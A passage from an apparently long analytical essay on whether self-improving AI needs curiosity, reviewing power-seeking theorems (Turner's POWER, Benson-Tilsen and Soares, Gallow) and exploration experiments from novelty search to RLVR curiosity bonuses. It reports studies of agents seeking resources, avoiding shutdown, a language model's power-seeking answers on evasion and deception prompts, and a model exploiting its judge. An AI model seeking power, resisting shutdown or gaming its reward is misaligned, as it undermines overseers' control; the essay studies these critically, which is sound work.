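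Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. For the realistic agent, they prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result of this kind for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their result holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

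Because the agent in the theorem starts out optimal, no rewrite can improve its decisions. The model also has no penalty for thinking time, so a rewrite that halved it would have no value. The theorem therefore describes the changes a perfect planner would refuse, without showing which changes an imperfect planner would look for.

Self-modification bears on curiosity because it could stop an agent from exploring. Designers often make an agent explore by having it choose some of its moves at random, say 5 per cent. A realistic agent would normally count those moves as a loss, so it might rewrite itself to stop making them. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem, since an agent that explores too little can get stuck with a false picture of the world.

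An agent with curiosity in its utility function would have no such reason to remove it. The framework also covers "knowledge-seeking" agents, whose utility is higher the less probable their history has been. By the same theorem, a realistic agent of this kind would keep its preference for improbable histories, just as the chess agent keeps its goal of winning. Whether curiosity survives self-modification may therefore depend on whether designers put it in the utility function or only add it to the behaviour.

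### Resources as a means to any goal

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the pursuit of resources by an agent that can act in each region of a divided universe. Resources determine which actions are available, and some actions produce more resources. The agent's utility, measured at the end, is the sum of its utilities for the regions, U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ, and the agent follows a strategy that maximizes it.

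The theorems concern what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses plus some extra. If one is available in a region the agent doesn't care about, and the agent can fit it into its other plans, taking it does no harm, so at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If the extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without resources from that region, every optimal strategy does so. The same is true of a region the agent does care about, if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that region could matter to the agent.

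A toy universe illustrates the last case. Each region is a row of zeros and ones, and the agent's goal is to have more ones. It can burn a digit for a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a zero into a one. If a one is worth 0.4 in region B and 1 in region A, the agent will burn a one in B to make a one in A, for a net gain of 0.6.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, because the agent is outside the universe it acts on. They suggest treating computing power as a resource that lets the agent act more often. Suppose the agent has 1,000 turns but can act on only one in every hundred, which gives it ten actions. If it could use the first three to acquire a faster processor and then act on every turn, it would have 700 actions left. An agent whose goal benefits from more than ten actions would have reason to upgrade, provided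 the gain outweighs the loss of the three actions. An agent that needs ten or fewer would have no reason to, because only the final result counts, not how soon it is reached.

In this example, however, faster processing helps because the modeller assumes that it unlocks more actions. The agent also knows from the start how to get the processor and exactly what to do with it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their assumptions make the agent more or less omniscient. They leave agents with limited abilities, which have the most to gain from improving themselves, to future research, but suggest that such agents might have further reasons to seek computing power and to become more rational.

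In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considers the results plausible but unsurprising, since we already knew that an agent would exploit whatever it doesn't care about. He also points out that the designers choose how much each region matters. If they made the human region matter a great deal, the agent would want to move resources into it. The same could apply to upgrades. If the designers treated the agent's own code as a region and penalized unreviewed changes heavily enough, the theorems would no longer imply that the agent makes such changes.

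### How many goals favour having more options

Benson-Tilsen and Soares work out what an agent with a given goal would do, while Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how many goals would favour a given action. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards. An optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

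They define the POWER of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, and E takes the mean over reward functions.

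Suppose an agent must go left or right. Left leads to state A, where the agent stays forever. Right leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to B, C or D and then stay there. All rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1.

- At A, the agent has no choices left. POWER is the average of a single draw, which is 1/2.
- At the junction, it can take the best of three draws. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 3/4.
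- A very patient agent goes right whenever the best of the four final states is B, C or D. Each of the four is equally likely to be best, so three quarters of reward functions favour going right.

This result holds only if the agent is patient. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare A with the junction itself, and would be equally likely to prefer either.

The three-quarters figure doesn't depend on independent rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four final states in 24 orders. The highest number lands on A in six of them and on B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues generalise this argument to show that, under certain conditions, when one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They apply this to Pac-Man, keeping the rules but varying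 the reward. Dying leads immediately to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best choice. In another small example from the paper, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Similarly, upgrading before a short, easy task might take an agent longer than just doing the task.

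### When an upgrade counts as more options

These theorems do not mention self-improvement. Applying them to the example means replacing "go left" with "start work" and "go right" with "upgrade myself". The upgrade then has more options only under further assumptions:

- *It makes new outcomes possible.* An optimal agent already follows the best of all available policies, so making it more intelligent adds nothing. Faster hardware could add something, if it let the agent reach states that were previously out of reach.
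- *It closes nothing off.* Every outcome of starting work needs a counterpart after the upgrade. A deadline could break this condition, and so could owners who switch off any program that rewrites itself.
- *The choice is a real fork.* If the agent can start work now and upgrade later, or undo an upgrade, both actions can lead to the same outcomes, and counting outcomes favours neither.
- *Goals are spread evenly over outcomes.* "Won the match after upgrading" and "won the match without upgrading" are different states, and the count includes reward functions that value only one of them. A goal that concerns only the result of the match gives both states the same reward. For that goal, having more states on the upgraded side is no advantage in itself.

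The share of reward functions for which upgrading is optimal also depends on how reliable the upgrade is. Suppose the upgrade fails with probability q, and a failure leaves the agent in a state with reward 0 under every reward function. With the same uniform draws as before, the share falls from 3/4 to (1 − q) × 3/4. If the upgrade fails one time in three, the share is one half.

Turner and colleagues come closest to discussing self-improvement in an appendix on agents that are not optimal. They imagine an agent with five possible final states, two of which are almost impossible to find because only one of an astronomically large number of actions leads to each. They measure POWER by the best policy the agent knows, rather than by the optimal policy. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random has POWER of 1/2. Learning to reach the three easy states raises this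 to 3/4, and learning to reach all five raises it to 5/6.

The appendix therefore gives a formal sense in which getting better at planning is useful for goals in general. It measures this benefit but does not prove that an agent would choose to pursue it. The gains also shrink, from 1/4 for the first step to 1/12 for the second, which involves a vastly harder search.

### Gallow's random desires

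Another way to make "almost any goal" precise is to give an agent random desires and work out what it would probably choose. J. Dmitri Gallow's draft took this approach and put a limit of 50 per cent on the chance that the agent would choose cognitive enhancement. In the published version, *Instrumental divergence* (2024), Gallow finds that random desires still produce some predictable biases. The agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its existing desires. Thorstad's summary adds a third bias, towards keeping options open.

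A small example shows how a bias against chance can arise. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions with definite outcomes and a coin toss between two other outcomes. If its desires for the four outcomes are independent draws between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best action with probability 7/24, or about 29 per cent, while each definite action is best about 35 per cent of the time. The value of the coin toss is the average of two desires, so it is less often very high and less likely to exceed the values of both definite actions. If there were only one definite action, the coin toss would be best half the time.

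Gallow concedes much to the convergence view. Bostrom predicted the bias towards preserving desires, and the preference for open options resembles the result Turner and colleagues prove. But Gallow does not list self-improvement among the biases, and whether they make it more likely depends on the upgrade. A tested speed-up that leaves the agent's desires alone and gives it more choices would fit all three biases. A redesign with unpredictable results might offer more choices, but it would leave more to chance and could change what the agent wants. When a reader asked about a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would outweigh the others.

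He also thinks critics could most reasonably challenge his assumption about how probability is spread over possible desires. This matters because developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad similarly objects that theorems that say little about designers show at most that designers need to exercise some judgment, and don't show what will happen once they have. The objection can support either side. Developers often want systems to do difficult things, such as winning games or finding cures, and greater ability helps with most of those. But they can also add goals that count against unsupervised changes. The 50 per cent limit is therefore not an estimate for the systems people will actually build.

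### From optimal agents to trained ones

Even a theorem showing that self-improvement would help with a wide range of goals would not show that agents will pursue it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes Gallow's distinction between the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Thorstad makes the same distinction. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he has other goals, such as fairness.

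The theorems about optimal policies avoid part of this problem because an optimal agent, by definition, maximises its expected reward. But Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of its environment. They expect their main conclusions to generalise but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

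*Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the approach to agents that are far from optimal, including some that learn from experience. It assumes that the decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. This is a much weaker assumption than perfect planning. But the result describes a tendency across many possible settings, so it can't be used to predict which tendencies a particular training process will produce. It also has little bearing on a system that cannot change its own code, such as an ordinary chess engine.

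In 2023, Turner criticised his earlier work in a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the original theorems. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning. The theorems assume that the agent maximises reward, which a trained agent may not do.

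Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for power-seeking tendencies in one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at different stages of training. At each stage they gave it the same 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and another AI model judged its answers. Before the model was trained on preferences between answers, 25 per cent of its answers showed power-seeking reasoning. The figure reached 46 per cent about 200 steps into a later stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and fell to 12 per cent by the end. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak, so the exact figures are uncertain.

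The later fall in the rate suggests that more training on a reward need not make a model's answers more power-seeking. If reinforcement learning simply moved models closer to power-seeking optimal policies, the rate should have kept rising. The fall does not contradict the theorems, because seizing resources or avoiding shutdown probably did not help solve the training problems. The prompts did not test self-improvement, so the experiment does not show whether a trained model would upgrade itself if it could.

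## Experiments in which curiosity or novelty search makes the difference

The theorems about optimal policies describe agents that have already found the best course of action. The exploration view is about how agents find it, and especially how they find improvements that look useless at first. Researchers have tested this view since the early 1990s. They reward agents for novelty or surprise, or run searches that ignore the task score, and compare the results with those of agents that pursue only the task.

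### How researchers turn curiosity into a number

An agent with a curiosity reward usually learns from a single total:

R = r(task) + β × r(curiosity)

The weight β sets how much the curiosity reward counts toward the total. Suppose a chess program earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and β is 0.1. A routine win with a curiosity reward of 2 is worth 1.2, while a bizarre loss with a curiosity reward of 15 is worth 1.5. The program will learn to lose in bizarre ways, so designers need to keep the weight small or reduce it during training.

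They also have to decide what to measure. The simplest choice is prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the observation:

r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, instead rewarded a robot for learning progress, the fall in its prediction error over time:

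r = average error in an earlier period − average error in the latest period

Schmidhuber's compression progress, set out in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), is a close relative. The agent keeps a record, h, of what it has observed and looks for patterns that let it store the record in fewer bits. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

r = C(h, before learning) − C(h, after learning)

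If the agent finds a rule that shrinks a 1,000-bit record to 400 bits, its reward is 600. It gets no further reward for applying the same rule to that record again.

The measures differ most when the agent meets random noise. Suppose the chess program can practise predicting either coin flips or the results of an unfamiliar endgame. The table shows how often it is wrong if it practises each in blocks of 100.

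| Block | Coin flips: wrong | Coin flips: progress | Endgame: wrong | Endgame: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 60% | – |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 25% | 15 points |
| 4 | 50% | 0 | 20% | 5 points |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 20% | 0 |

A program rewarded for prediction error will prefer the endgame at first. After one block of practice, however, the coin flips will always give it more errors than the endgame does. A program rewarded for progress will study the endgame until it has nothing more to learn there. A program rewarded for compression progress will also ignore the coin, because no rule can shorten a record of random flips.

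Learning progress is harder to use in practice than in the table, because the program has to estimate its error from a limited number of trials. In blocks of 100 flips, chance alone typically changes the error rate by about seven points from one block to the next, enough to hide the endgame's five-point gain in block 4. Blocks of 10,000 would cut the variation to about 0.7 points, but the program would take much longer to detect progress.

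### When a rising score leads away from the goal

Suppose a robot has to leave a maze and scores more the closer it ends up to the exit. A dead end runs to within two metres of the exit, on the wrong side of a wall. The real route first leads ten metres away from the exit. A search that keeps only robots with better scores will keep the robots that enter the dead end and discard every robot that sets off along the real route. Researchers call a problem deceptive when the steps that raise the score lead away from the solution.

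Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with simulated robots that had small neural networks as controllers. In each run, a program copied the robots with random changes, tried them in the maze and selected some to copy again. Score-driven search selected robots that ended near the exit. Novelty search selected robots that ended far from where others had ended, using the measure

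novelty(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

where d is distance and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest end points among current robots and an archive of earlier ones. Distance to the exit played no part in the selection.

| Method of selection | Runs that solved the easier maze | Average robots tried in the easier maze | Runs that solved the harder maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | about 18,000 | 39 of 40 |
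| Score | 40 of 40 | about 56,000 | 3 of 40 |

Selecting robots at random solved the harder maze in four of 40 runs, so selecting them by score was no better than having no guidance.

The result depends on how the researchers described the robots' behaviour. In a closed maze, a search that keeps reaching new end points must eventually reach the exit, but a search for new patterns of wheel movement might never get there. When Lehman and Stanley opened part of the outer wall, both methods usually failed, because the robots could keep finding new places outside the maze. Someone using novelty search therefore has to choose a kind of novelty that is likely to matter.

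The experiment also shows that a goal differs from the score a search uses to pursue it. The goal was to reach the exit, but distance from the exit was a bad measure of which robots were worth keeping. A robot with the same goal and a map would have walked away from the exit at once, without any preference for novelty. Novelty search helped because no map was available, and even then the preference for new behaviour was in the outer loop that selected the robots, not in any individual robot.

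### Montezuma's Revenge and the noisy television

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb ladders, cross gaps and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. DQN, the DeepMind system that matched professional human testers on many Atari games in 2015, scored zero on it. An agent that never reaches the key gets no reward to learn from.

In 2018, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI made progress on the game with a curiosity reward called random network distillation. A neural network with fixed random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network predicts well on familiar screens and badly on new ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a screen is:

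r = ‖predicted list − actual list‖²

With this reward, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without it and about 4,750 for an average human player. The benefit depended on the measure of novelty. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen averaged 400, less than the agent with no curiosity reward. On *Pitfall!*, another hard game, random network distillation scored −3, and the agent without it scored 0.

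Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get, the curiosity reward also affected where it went. It tended to stay near dangerous objects such as the skulls, which did not raise its score, apparently because surviving beside them produced rare screens.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, also from 2018, the same group and others tested the noise problem directly. They put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel to a random picture. Agents rewarded for prediction error became much slower at finding the goal, because they could always get an unpredictable picture from the television. Random network distillation removes one cause of this, since its target is fully determined by the current screen. But an endless supply of new pictures could still keep an agent at the television.

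Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, identified a different weakness. A curiosity reward shrinks as places become familiar. If an agent explores half of a corridor and then finds something interesting elsewhere, the first half of the corridor may no longer hold enough reward to draw it back, and it never sees the rest. Their method keeps an archive instead:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image, so that similar situations count as one place.
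2. It stores every place reached so far, with the route to it.
3. It picks a stored place, favouring those it has rarely visited, and returns there.
4. It takes random actions from that place and adds any new places to the archive.
5. When it has found high-scoring routes, it trains a neural network to reproduce them reliably.

Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and more than 650,000 when people supplied knowledge about the game, such as which features of the screen to track. In these experiments, it returned to places by restoring saved copies of the game, an advantage that agents outside games lack. It used no curiosity reward and explored by taking random actions, yet it scored far more than random network distillation. In this game, remembering promising places and going back to them worked better than seeking surprises.

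### Whether training on checkable answers narrows a language model

Language models start with knowledge that the Atari agents lacked, but a similar dispute exists about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming, and a program rewards correct answers. The dispute is over whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

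Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 5 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 17.5 to 45 per cent. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost always solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

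Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models did better with few attempts, but the untrained versions overtook them with many. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent with a single attempt but fell with 256 attempts.

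*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test. The test used 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. The paper also reports that longer training could modestly improve reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) claims more firmly than its evidence supports that such training does not expand a model's abilities. It cites a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which is a difference of one problem on a test of 30.

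One reason for the narrowing is that every correct answer earns the same reward. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that this favours whichever solution is already common. If a model finds one solution six times and another four times, training reinforces the first more often, which makes it still more common in the next round. Once a solution stops appearing, training can no longer reinforce it. They used three training methods to train a three-billion-parameter model on five kinds of problem, each with several correct solutions. The variety of the model's correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem. In the most extreme case, the number of programming problems it could solve in more than one way dropped from 73 of 128 to 22.

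The same researchers gave easier and harder versions of these problems to seven large models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered 99 per cent correctly, but two correct answers to the same problem differed only 23 per cent of the time. For the most varied of the small models, which got only 27 per cent right, they differed 57 per cent of the time. A model can therefore be highly accurate while its correct answers vary little. The comparison does not show that training on checkable answers reduced the large models' variety, because nobody tested them before that training.

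#### Evidence on the other side

Pass@k can credit a model for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if the reasoning is correct too. By that measure, training improved results at every number of attempts. This is a fair objection to tests that check only final answers, but it probably does not explain all of the earlier findings. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on a set of very hard school problems. The untrained model had answered 25 of them, and they found at least one sound solution for 24 of those. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

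The starting point of the comparison also matters. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a model to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. They could list every valid solution, so they could measure exactly how many the model found.

| Stage of training | Correct on one attempt | Problems solved within 256 attempts | Share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
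|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training at first widened the range of solutions the model found. From step 50 onwards, the model became more accurate but the range narrowed. It still ended up solving more problems and finding slightly more solutions than the untrained model, which did badly partly because fewer than 3 per cent of its answers had a valid format.

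Zhou and Li also found that the model could still complete some of the missing solutions if it was given the start. When they supplied only the first number and operation of a solution the model rarely tried, its success at completing that kind of solution rose from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. For self-improvement, failing to try an approach is less serious than losing the ability to carry it out, but an agent that never tries an approach won't discover what it leads to, even if it is capable of it.

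### What curiosity bonuses add to language models

If the problem is that models stop trying unusual solutions, a reward for unusual solutions should help. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, gave a model with four billion parameters a bonus for answers that the model itself found surprising. They measured surprise, B, by the average improbability of the words:

B = −(1/T) × [log p(word 1) + … + log p(word T)]

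R = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here r is the reward for correctness, ω is the weight of the bonus, and α scales the surprise. The second formula caps the bonus at a fraction, 1/κ, of the size of the task reward, so that the model cannot gain by producing gibberish. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1 and κ = 4. An answer with a scaled surprise of 0.1 earns 1.1 if correct and −0.9 if wrong. A very surprising answer reaches the cap and earns 1.25 if correct and −0.75 if wrong. Surprise raises the reward up to the cap, but a wrong answer always earns less than a correct one.

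With the curiosity bonus, the model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share it solved within 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent. These gains depended on removing the bonus later in training. When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus's weight constant, the average was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. Gradual reductions gave 48.7 and 49.7, and keeping the bonus strong before cutting it sharply gave 50.6.

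Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compared answers by the patterns of activity they produce inside the model. For each answer, h is a list of numbers that summarises this activity, and the reward is

R = r + β × hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

The matrix Σ summarises all the answers the model has just given to the same problem. If Σ starts with 1s on its diagonal, and three answers have h = (1, 0) while one has h = (0, 1), the diagonal becomes 4 and 2. Each of the three similar answers then has a novelty of 1/4, and the different one has 1/2. On the AIME 2024 problems, a model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model with ordinary training solved in 256. Ordinary training also reduced the number of problems solved when the model was given many attempts, and the bonus prevented this.

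Other methods widened the range of solutions without rewarding novelty. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found and trained it equally on all of them. In a model with half a billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 90 per cent compared with a standard method, and nearly doubled the variety of correct answers. Several methods that reward variety had helped on some kinds of problem, but not consistently. As in Go-Explore, the store kept discoveries that the learner would otherwise have abandoned, but it could not supply solutions the model had never found.

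That limit matters for problems beyond a model's current ability. Common training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 1/8, so the success scores 7/8 above average and each failure 1/8 below. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. The same difficulty arises in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent gets no reward until it reaches the first key.

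In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a teacher to ordinary training. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed ordinary training on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, while ordinary training alone lowered it by 0.5. This method widened the range of problems the models could solve more than most of the bonuses did, although the experiments used different models and tests. But it requires a teacher who can already solve the problems, and a system working beyond what anyone else knows may not have one.

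### The claim that fixed objectives stall

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman extend the maze result into a general argument that the steps towards an ambitious discovery rarely resemble the discovery. The people who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers, and would probably not have developed the tubes if they had kept only inventions that calculated better. Stanley and Lehman accept that people can pursue modest objectives directly, and apply their argument only to objectives so distant that nobody knows the steps.

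Part of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. One visitor bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, had a computer try to evolve pictures that visitors had found, by selecting for resemblance to them. It mostly failed, even though the pictures were known to be reachable. This is good evidence that selecting for resemblance to a target can be a bad way to reach it, but weaker evidence against having a target, since the visitors also contributed their judgement about which pictures were promising.

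Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) applied the idea to building AI. It proposed an outer loop of algorithms that searches for learning systems and generates novelty by inventing environments to train them, so that new challenges keep appearing as old ones become easy.

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness as the ability to keep making discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from. A superhuman AI must be able to make such discoveries, so their conclusion that it must be open-ended follows almost directly from the definition. For that reason, we can infer little from it about how to build the system or what it would want. They list reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary algorithms as possible routes to open-endedness. Treating self-improvement as a possible source of open-endedness is nearly the reverse of claiming that self-improvement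 needs open-endedness first.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether progress stalls under a fixed objective. They trained a small language model to write stories, rewarding it for meeting a list of criteria. When the list stayed fixed, the model's win rate against its untrained version levelled off at about 55 to 65 per cent. Another version started with one criterion and received a new one every 100 steps, with half the weight always on the newest. Its win rate reached about 75 per cent by step 1,300, and its stories stayed more varied. This version also used a different method of judging, in which a frozen copy of the original model compared stories in pairs instead of scoring each one, but it also outperformed baselines whose criteria did not change.

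The plateau occurred because the model had learned to exploit the judge. With fixed criteria, the reward kept rising after the stories had stopped getting better. The criteria failed as a measure of a good story, but the aim of writing good stories stayed the same throughout. The model did not choose the new criteria, since the training procedure took the list as an input.

#### Whether fixed purposes must saturate

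Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, an argument published in October 2026, go further and hold that an agent with fixed purposes must eventually stop developing. A purpose determines which signals have any meaning for the agent. Let D be the set of those signals, and let P(E) be the best performance the agent could achieve after experience E. If more experience never makes performance worse, and performance has an upper limit, then it rises towards a ceiling

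P* = sup{P(E) : E ⊆ D}

and levels off, however much computing power the agent has. To go further, the agent must adopt a new purpose that makes other signals meaningful. They compare this with a design by He and colleagues in which agents stop learning once their existing values are satisfied, and propose a built-in directive to construct new purposes whenever the old ones are exhausted. They call this part of the paper a design rationale and not a formal theory.

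A goal's ceiling may be very far away: a chess program that wins 60 per cent of its games might need thousands of improvements to get close to 100 per cent. Some goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, have no obvious ceiling. The argument also depends on the assumption that a purpose settles in advance which information is relevant. A program whose goal is to win can discover that a compiler manual is relevant, and then has a reason to read it without acquiring a new final goal. The directive to construct new purposes is itself a fixed purpose of the design. The argument therefore favours some fixed goals over others, but it does not show that self-improvement must end because a goal is fixed.

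The paper's main theorem is more rigorous but concerns something else. It shows that a closed, deterministic program cannot keep adding, at every stage, at least one bit of information that nobody could derive from the earlier stages. If it could, its history would contain at least a million bits after a million stages. But anyone can reproduce that history from the program and the number of stages, which together take roughly 1,040 bits, plus a constant, if the program is 1,000 bits long.

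Adding a curiosity reward to a closed program does not exempt it from this theorem, because the program is still closed and only slightly longer. As Hegelich and colleagues say, a program can escape the theorem by taking in information from outside, which any agent does when it plays opponents, runs experiments or reads. Their measure of novelty also counts random noise, because every coin flip adds a bit that nobody could have derived, so a system could meet the theorem's condition by watching the noisy television.

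### From exploration to curiosity as a final goal

These experiments are strong evidence that some hard problems need exploration, but much weaker evidence that self-improvement needs an agent that values discovery for its own sake. None of the systems changed its own method of improvement, so the results apply to recursive self-improvement only if searching for better designs is like searching a maze.

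Suppose a chess program wins 60 per cent of its games, and a loop improves it by keeping only changes that raise its score. The loop will find a faster search routine, because that helps immediately. A completely different design might win 40 per cent at first and 75 per cent after ten rounds of tuning, but the loop would discard it after the first test. A loop that tuned every design for ten rounds before judging it would find this one, but with a thousand candidate designs that would take 10,000 rounds. The search needs some way of choosing which low-scoring designs to keep tuning.

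Looking for novelty is one way to choose what to pursue. Go-Explore and the store of solutions show that a memory can largely fill the same role, and the teacher experiment shows that outside knowledge can too. An agent that understands chess programming might also pick a promising design because it can see why the design should eventually work. The more an agent knows about where improvements tend to lie, the less it needs to look for novelty.

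A curiosity reward in training also does not necessarily produce an agent that wants novelty. The successful robots in the maze experiment came from a search for novelty, but the skill they had was driving to the exit. The best schedule Dai and colleagues tested removed the curiosity bonus before training ended. The model may have kept useful habits from the earlier stage, but nothing in the experiment indicates that it acquired a new final goal or would have performed better with one.

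An agent that valued discovery for its own sake might be worse at improving itself. It could spend its time watching the television, or study bird migration when its own code needed work. It would have reason to improve itself if that led to more discoveries, but a chess program would have the same instrumental reason if improving itself led to more wins. Curiosity as a final goal would help most if the kind of novelty the agent valued happened to lead to better designs.

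An agent most needs something like curiosity in a task where it has no successes to learn from, no teacher, and too little knowledge to tell which untried option is more promising. It must choose by a rule that does not depend on past reward in that task. Designers can supply this rule as a bonus or build it into the outer loop. The agent might also bring it from earlier tasks, if it learned from their rewards that trying unfamiliar things tends to lead to reward.

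## Experiments in which exploration arises from an ordinary reward

An agent that pursues only task reward can still have a reason to try something unfamiliar, as the chess program had reason to test a new opening. Researchers have found that ordinary training teaches agents to explore for this reason in some tasks but to avoid exploring in others.

### When trying something new pays

Suppose an agent can choose between two options each turn. The known option pays 0.5. The unknown one pays a fixed amount, which is 0.8 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. The unknown option is worth 0.2 on average, so trying it once costs 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. But one time in four, the agent discovers an option that pays 0.3 more than the known one on every later turn, an average gain of 0.075 a turn. If N turns remain, including the trial, the agent should try the unknown option when

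0.075 × (N − 1) > 0.3

which means when more than five turns remain. With 20 turns left, trying it raises the expected total by 1.125.

Whether the agent should try the unknown option depends on its circumstances. The trial would be a pure loss if the option's payoff changed at random every turn or if the agent forgot the outcome. An impatient agent with unlimited turns, which values each turn at a fraction γ of the one before, should try the option only if γ is above 0.8.

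The agent must also act on what it learns. Suppose on each later turn it chooses a good option it has discovered only with probability p, and otherwise goes back to the known option. With ten turns left, the average gain falls from 0.675 to 0.675p, which exceeds the loss of 0.3 only if p is above about 0.44. At the start of training, p may be far lower.

### Training without a reward for exploring

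Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that task reward alone produces exploration, provided that the task recurs, the agent remembers its past experience, and training credits early actions with rewards that come much later. These conditions are close to those in the reply to Soares's post about curiosity.

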